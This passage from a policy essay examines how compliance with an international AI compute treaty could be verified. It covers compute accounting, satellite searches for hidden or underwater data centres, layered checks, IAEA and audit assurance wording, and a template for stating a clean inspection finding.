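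Even if all of this worked perfectly, a million valid proofs would provide no evidence about what else the data centre was doing. Other chips in the same building could be training a new model. A proof also can't show whether a reply helped someone with a banned task. This is why the table lists "No" in every entry for FlashProve's kind of check, although that kind of check is very good at detecting a substituted model.

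To reach a conclusion about the whole data centre, a verifier has to account for all the time its chips were available. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s, each capable of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. Over 90 days, they provide 2.16 million chip-hours. If verified work explains 95% of those, the remaining 5% is enough for about 1.6 × 10^23 operations.

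That would be reassuring under the ban on training runs above 10^24 operations proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). But at a site with 100,000 chips, an unexplained 5% would be enough for about 16 such runs, so large sites need much more complete accounts.

### Finding hidden data centres

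Taps, workload monitors and proofs can't cover a data centre that nobody has found. Satellites are most likely to find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 53%, so the test alone doesn't show that small sites are undetectable. But smaller sites use cooling equipment much like that of hospitals and offices, and they far outnumber large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

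These results are for data centres that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out actively concealed sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other verification methods.

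How much a missed site matters depends on the threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared ban training runs only above 10^27 operations, a limit 1,000 times higher than Scher and colleagues'. At the chip speed assumed above, a hidden cluster would reach the two limits in these times:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
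| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years |

Satellites could therefore do much more to support a limit of 10^27 than one of 10^24, which even a very small site could exceed within a year.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, inside capsules that are hard to open. Heat sensors would probably miss a working site unless the water was shallow and calm. Satellites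 would be more likely to detect it during construction and maintenance, when shipyards and cable-laying ships are visible. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or one disguised as an industrial plant more likely, but they don't dismiss the underwater risk.

Recent estimates mostly concern how much hardware could stay hidden. A comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposed US–China agreement, quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The similarity of these figures shouldn't increase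 our confidence much, because they all concern the same plan. The project also acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert efforts and that it remains very uncertain.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips. If 0.1% to 1.4% of them went missing, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. At the speed of an H100, 20,000 chips would take a day and a half to perform 10^24 operations and four years to perform 10^27. With 280,000 chips, 10^27 operations would take about three and a half months. Their own upper bound is higher, at roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner, but an effort to locate the largest data centres found sites holding only 15% of the total.

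There is less evidence about how soon a search would succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method. The same search could be adequate for enforcing a threshold of 10^27 operations but nearly useless for one of 10^24. Suppose a search had a 30% chance of finding a given site each year. A site with 10,000 H100s would have a 49% chance of going undetected for two years, long enough for about 250 runs of 10^24 operations. It would have only about a 6% chance of going undetected for the eight years it needed to reach 10^27.

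A hidden project might also fall behind the declared ones. AI Futures Project expects rapid progress once AI does most AI research, and its best guess is that this progress would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power (80% interval 3.5 to 8). That would give other governments more time to respond, provided they found the project.

### When every check is clean but the rule fails

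An agreement can also fail when every party complies and every check works, as in the earlier case of an outdated threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verifying how many operations a developer used to train a model doesn't show that the limit on operations addresses the risk.

A computation threshold is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what developers can achieve with the same amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 8 × 10^24 operations today would take 10^24 in three years and half that in four. By then, a developer could train it without breaking the ban, and inspectors who measured the run perfectly would find that it complied.

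A training threshold also leaves out computation after training. A permitted model might work on one problem for 100 times longer, or thousands of copies might work on it together. The taps would record permitted inference, and FlashProve could confirm that every reply came from the permitted model, even if the combined system could do what the threshold was meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart note that future agreements may need to focus on inference or on further training of finished models.

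Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Inspectors would find this much harder to verify than a limit on training, because a researcher can develop an idea with few chips or none. The proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Scher and colleagues think that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that further advances could weaken it.

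Governments could instead keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. But each tenfold reduction lets a hidden cluster a tenth of the size break the rule in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would become infeasible first, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would be less affected. Lowering the threshold can therefore make violations harder to detect, so the parties have to judge the threshold and the search methods together.

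Exemptions create another gap. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices, so negotiators may be tempted to exempt military use. The 1963 test ban similarly left out underground tests. An exemption for 2% of the world's AI chips would cover about 400,000 chips, more than the 280,000 at the top of AI Futures Project's range for secret diversion. A clean result for the other 98% could be accurate and still not cover the programme that most worries the other side.

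### Layers that can fail together

Since every check has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. These are security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They call the layers "largely independent" and believe each could eventually verify compliance on its own. The proposal covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months, so it isn't meant to catch small clusters.

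If two layers each detect 70% of violations, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent, but 30% when the same evasion defeats both. Six independent layers at the same detection rate would miss fewer than one violation in 1,000.

The layers may share some weaknesses but not all. Suppose that 10% of violations use a method that defeats every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer detects 70% of all violations, two layers would miss about 14%, three about 11% and six about 10%, so adding layers after the first few would help very little. An adaptive evader who knew the shared weakness would use it every time, and all six layers would miss the violation.

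Several of the proposed layers share weaknesses. Taps and power sensors both need physical protection inside the data centre, and both may depend on a separate computing cluster that the two governments trust to analyse the results. One of Harack and colleagues' schemes also requires special verification hardware and a data centre that each side has verified. An operator who could tamper with that shared data centre unnoticed might defeat every layer that relied on it. Moving the run to a hidden site would defeat both the taps and the power sensors.

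Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a hidden site, but Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on whether those accomplices can lie successfully. If each of 500 people in a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one would report it would be over 99%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Even the figure for 500 people could be far too high if a threat against them or their families kept them all silent.

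These methods could still provide some assurance soon, because they need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues think an evader could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues argue that investing in research now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, so money may not be the main obstacle. Researchers still have to build many of these devices and have other people attack them, preferably several layers at once.

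## How to word a clean finding

"The site is compliant" is a claim about everything that happened at a site, and no inspection described so far could support it. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors have been writing clean findings for decades. Both use a short list of standard phrases, each of which requires a certain amount of evidence.

### "All" and "declared" nuclear material

The IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement every year with its conclusions about the states where it checks nuclear material. There were 190 such states in 2025. Inspectors carried out almost 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News.

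The best result a state can get is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which the agency calls the broader conclusion. The narrower conclusion, that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", concerns whether a state's declaration is correct. The broader one also concerns whether the declaration is complete.

For the narrower conclusion, inspectors compare a state's accounts with what they count and measure, and must find no indication that the state diverted declared material. For the broader one, they must also find no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. That requires the extra information and access that come with an Additional Protocol, followed by an evaluation of the state as a whole. Accepting the protocol isn't enough by itself, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that 63 states with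 one in force were still waiting for the evaluation to finish.

| State's position in 2025 | States | IAEA conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement but no protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
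| Outdated agreement for small quantities | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None for material at several facilities |
| Five nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel and Pakistan | 8 | Only about the material or facilities under safeguards |

The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and the narrower one for 95. The 11 states without a conclusion mostly have little or no nuclear material, but the agency does not infer from this that they have nothing to hide. It explains that their old agreements suspend both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to verify, so inspectors have no declaration to check.

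A state can also lose the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine received only the narrower conclusion for 2025, though the agency found no indication of a proliferation concern. The European Union said conditions outside Ukraine's control had again prevented the agency from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared.

Both conclusions are worded positively, although each depends on inspectors not having found something. The agency can't calculate its chance of finding a secret plant, so the broader conclusion is a judgement that the search was good enough. A reader can't tell from the wording how likely the search was to miss something.

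### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff.

The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If all of it were enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity.

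Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025. In September it agreed on procedures for new inspections, but it cancelled the agreement in November. PBS reported in February 2026 that Iran had let inspectors into the facilities that had not been bombed at least once since June 2025, but that they had not returned to the bombed ones. Inspections stopped again after new attacks began on 28 February. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

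The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its June report on Iran, lists what the agency can't verify, including the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges, and whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The agency has also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors normally use seals, cameras and records to connect one visit with the next. Once that connection is lost, they have to establish again what is there.

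In November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Iran had ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times).

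This third outcome is easily mistaken for a clean result or for a finding that Iran diverted uranium. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that there is no evidence that Iran is building a bomb, but that the agency can't confirm that the programme is exclusively peaceful (Fakti's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran* quotes both statements). The two statements are consistent because inspectors can't find evidence in a building they can't enter.

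Before the attacks, Iran's government had already concluded too much from a lack of evidence. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna argued in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature of Iran's nuclear program". That would follow only if inspectors would probably have found evidence of any diversion, and at the time they were still asking about several undeclared locations.

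A refusal of access can be evidence of diversion, though often weak evidence. Suppose a state that had diverted material would refuse access 90% of the time, and a bombed state that had diverted nothing would refuse 60% of the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds of diversion by 1.5, which raises a 10% prior to about 14%. The figures are invented, but they show that a refusal is weaker evidence when the state has an innocent reason to refuse.

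In September 2026, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A state can be found in non-compliance for breaching its duty to cooperate, even if no one has shown that it diverted material. The essay *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that "non-compliance" has no agreed definition and appears in neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements, so readers can take it to mean almost anything from late paperwork to a secret bomb.

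Iran also shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. The agency's earlier timeliness goal was one month for uranium that a state could use directly in a weapon. By November 2026, inspectors had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors grade their findings by how much work they have done. In a full audit of a company's accounts, they aim for reasonable assurance, which the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) define as high but not absolute. If they obtain it and find no serious problem, they give a positive opinion that the accounts present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects". A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions people make based on the accounts.

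In a review, which is cheaper than an audit, auditors mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together. This gives limited assurance, and the auditors word their conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts are materially wrong.

Someone who barely looked could use that phrase truthfully. To address this, the standards for limited assurance require enough work to raise a reader's confidence by a meaningful amount. The report must also summarise what the practitioner did, without which the phrase is worth little.

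Sometimes auditors can't get the evidence they need, perhaps because a fire destroyed the records or because managers won't hand them over. This is a scope limitation. If the possible effect on the accounts is material but confined to one part of them, the auditors give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. If the effect could be both material and pervasive, they issue a disclaimer, stating that they do not express an opinion at all. (An adverse opinion is different. It means that they have the evidence, and it shows that the accounts are seriously wrong.)

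Under these rules, Ukraine's result resembles a qualified opinion, and Iran's is close to a disclaimer because evidence is missing for most of its enriched uranium.

Auditors who can't gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance can't use that as a reason to switch to a limited assurance engagement, which has weaker wording. This rule comes from the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. AI inspectors would need the same rule. Without it, a team that the operator had kept out of half the building could still report that nothing had come to its attention.

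### The audit risk model

Neither level of assurance comes with a number, but auditors have a simple model for deciding how much work to do:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors then miss it. The auditors can't change the first two risks, so they assess them and adjust their own work to bring the product of all three down to an acceptable level.

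Suppose auditors accept an audit risk of 5% and put inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%, so their tests have to catch 87.5% of material misstatements that the controls miss. If the controls turn out to be useless, control risk rises to 100% and the same tests leave an audit risk of 10%.

The model uses the same quantities as the earlier formula for belief after a clean result. Inherent risk times control risk is the prior, *p*, and detection risk is 1 − *cq*. Their product is the chance, before the audit, that a misstatement exists and the auditors miss it. The chance that a clean opinion is wrong is higher, because it excludes audits that end in a finding. In the example, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.6), or about 7.7%.

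Multiplying the three can also suggest more precision than the inputs have. The ISAs treat assessing these risks as a matter of judgement rather than exact measurement, and auditors often rate them as high, medium or low.

An adaptive evader can raise all three risks together. ISA 240, the standard on fraud, warns that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement due to fraud than one due to error. A fraudster may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditors, and several people working together can make false evidence convincing. Fraud by senior managers is especially hard to find because they can override the company's controls. In the example, such an override would raise control risk to 100%. If forgery also raised detection risk to 60%, audit risk would be 48% instead of 5%.

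The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the ISAs, issued a revised ISA 240 in 2025. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies it will first affect the 2027 accounts. The revision keeps the warning about fraud but makes clear that the difficulty of detecting it does not reduce auditors' responsibilities. It strengthens the requirements for professional scepticism and following up suspected fraud. In reports on publicly traded companies, auditors will also have to describe the fraud-related matters that were among the most significant in the audit.

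### Wirecard's clean opinions

Wirecard, a German payments company, received clean opinions from the audit firm EY for about a decade, through its 2018 accounts. In June 2020, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard said it held in trustee accounts in Asia. That was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Two Philippine banks said the documents used as evidence of the money were false. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

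In their earlier opinions, Wirecard's auditors stated with reasonable assurance that the company's accounts gave a true and fair view of its finances. They also gave the standard warning that an audit can't guarantee to find every material misstatement. The warning was accurate, but every such report includes it, so investors could not have learned from it that anything about Wirecard's cash was unusual.

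The audit covered the cash, but the evidence for it was poor. Auditors usually confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not done this with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. If so, EY got its evidence through the people whose claims it was supposed to check.

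EY described the Wirecard affair as an elaborate fraud involving several parties, which even a very thorough audit might not have uncovered. This is partly fair, since ISA 240 warns about forgery and collusion. But Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, and fined five auditors. A Munich court had already declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

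Wirecard also got a "cannot conclude" result and presented it as good news. It had hired KPMG, another audit firm, to investigate press reports of false accounting. On 22 April 2020, Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet manipulation. In the report, published six days later, KPMG said it had been unable to establish whether much of the disputed revenue existed, partly because Wirecard's partners had not supplied the evidence.

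Investors needed to know that the evidence for a large part of the cash came from a trustee and not from the bank. They would have learned much more from one sentence about this in the 2018 opinion than they did from the standard warning, and more general caution would not have helped them.

### Assurance levels for audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded system for auditing AI companies. Auditors would get confidential access to a company's models, records and staff to check its claims about safety and security. The system has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditors have to rely on the company's word.

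At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. Auditors would take still less for granted at AAL-3, but they could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

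Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So a clean result from any AI audit available today does not rule out that the company deceived its auditors, as Wirecard did. The result may still be useful if the company has little reason to lie. A treaty between rival governments would need assurance much closer to AAL-4.

"Rule out" is probably too strong a phrase for a clean finding. Auditors would need to say how large a deception they could detect, with what probability, and against which attempts to fool them. Financial auditors promise only a high level of assurance, even though their standards have had far longer to develop.

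The proposal is more convincing on how long findings stay valid. An AI company may change its model or the surrounding software at any time, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire automatically when those assumptions or conditions no longer hold. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from an evaluation of one component.

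An Illinois law requires AI audits from 2028. To judge how much a clean audit proves, readers of the reports will still need to know what access the auditors had and how much they accepted without checking.

### A template and a rewritten finding

In the running example, inspectors have now examined 206 of the data centre's 1,000 records and found no sign of a violation. The table rewords "the site is compliant" as a finding that another government could check. The dates are invented.

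| Field | Entry for the data centre |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inspectors identified no undeclared training run above the threshold in the records they examined |
| Place and period | One declared data centre, 1 July to 30 September |
| Items examined and how chosen | 206 of 1,000 workload records, drawn at random after the operator had committed to the full set |
| Smallest violation detectable | Ten false records, at a 90% detection probability and with perfect recognition; a single false record would be found only 21% of the time |
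| Detection probability and its basis | For ten false records, 90% by the sampling formula if inspectors recognise every one they draw; about 60% if they recognise 43% |
| Worst tested evasion | 43% recognition for a disguise that the detector's developers had held out; evaders who had studied an earlier version reduced its detection rate to 6% |
| Assumptions | The draw was random, the monitoring data were genuine, and missing one false record did not make inspectors more likely to miss the next |
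| Exclusions | Runs without a record, other sites, runs split into pieces below the threshold, and anything outside the period |
| Expiry | 31 December, or earlier if the chips or software change or someone finds a better evasion |

A version for ministers and the public could be much shorter:

> Inspectors examined 206 of the data centre's 1,000 workload records for July to September, chosen at random, and identified no undeclared training run. If ten of the 1,000 records had been false, inspectors would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one if they recognised every false record they examined, or about 60% if they recognised only 43% of them, the rate measured in evasion tests. This finding does not cover other sites or training runs that have no record.

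The finding is worded "identified no undeclared training run" because "none of the records was an undeclared training run" would imply that the inspectors recognise every false record, and the tests show that they may not.

The assumptions matter as much as the headline probability. At the 43% recognition rate, the probability of detection falls from about 60% to 39% if a single disguise fools the inspectors either every time or never. If the evader has studied the detector in use and reduces recognition to 6%, the probability of detection falls to about 12%. A verifier who expects the other state to have a copy of the detector should put the 12% figure in the public version.

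The smallest detectable violation can also change how readers interpret the finding. If a large run fits in one record, the chance of catching it drops from 21% to about 9% at the 43% recognition rate. If the other government mainly worries about a single large run, the inspectors chose the wrong sample, and the template shows this before anyone relies on the result.

If a finding about July to September expires on 31 December, nobody should treat it as evidence about current activity from that date, although expiry does not make it false. A finding can also weaken in retrospect. If someone discovers a new disguise in November, the inspectors have to recalculate how strong the evidence from their September result is.

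### Whether the qualifications do more harm than good

Officials may object that nobody can use a finding with nine fields. A minister has to decide whether to stay in an agreement, and opponents of the agreement will quote the 40% chance of missing a violation and ignore the rest. The inspected state may feel insulted by such a finding after opening its data centre.

Inspectors have good reason to consider how governments might misuse their words. The Business Times noted that military action against Iran had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. This doesn't show that the findings caused the attacks, but Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks.

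But the doubt would remain even if the inspectors left out the qualifications. A government that later learned of the 43% recognition rate would wonder what else the inspectors had withheld, and discovering a single hidden run would discredit every previous statement that the site was compliant. By contrast, the OPCW confirmed that Syria's declared chemicals were gone but never called the declaration complete, so the discovery of undeclared weapons did not discredit the OPCW.

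The figures also make the finding more useful for a decision, because a government can use them to update its estimate of the probability of a violation, which it could not do from "the site is compliant" alone. If its prior for a violation involving ten false records is 10%, a clean result lowers that to about 1% if the detection probability is 90%, and to about 4% if it is 60%. Both results assume that the records cover every place where the violation could be. If they cover only half of those places, the 4% becomes about 7%.

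Too many qualifications can do harm when they are all generic, like the standard warning in Wirecard's audit opinions. A useful test is whether removing a qualification could change a reader's decision. This test would keep a statement that the inspection excluded other sites and drop a statement that no inspection is perfect.

Much of the political risk comes from arguing about standards after a result is in. Governments could agree beforehand that, say, a 60% chance of detecting a stated violation counts as satisfactory for one quarter. They could then report results using a few fixed grades, as the IAEA and auditors do, each backed by the full template. An opponent who quoted the 40% chance of missing the violation would be attacking a figure that both governments had accepted, and would have to explain why it was good enough when they signed.

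Fixed grades should also make a weaker result seem less like an accusation. The IAEA gives 95 states its narrower conclusion, and this seems to cause little controversy for most of them. Caveats would probably be more controversial if the agency decided case by case whether to add them, because each one would then look like a sign that it suspected the state.

Some details should stay confidential, including how the worst evasion tested works. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted reports while company boards, executives and sometimes regulators see the full text. For a treaty, both governments could receive the full template and publish the short version. The inspectors should write the short version, and the agreement should forbid either government to edit it, so that other countries can notice if a government releases only the sentence that suits it.
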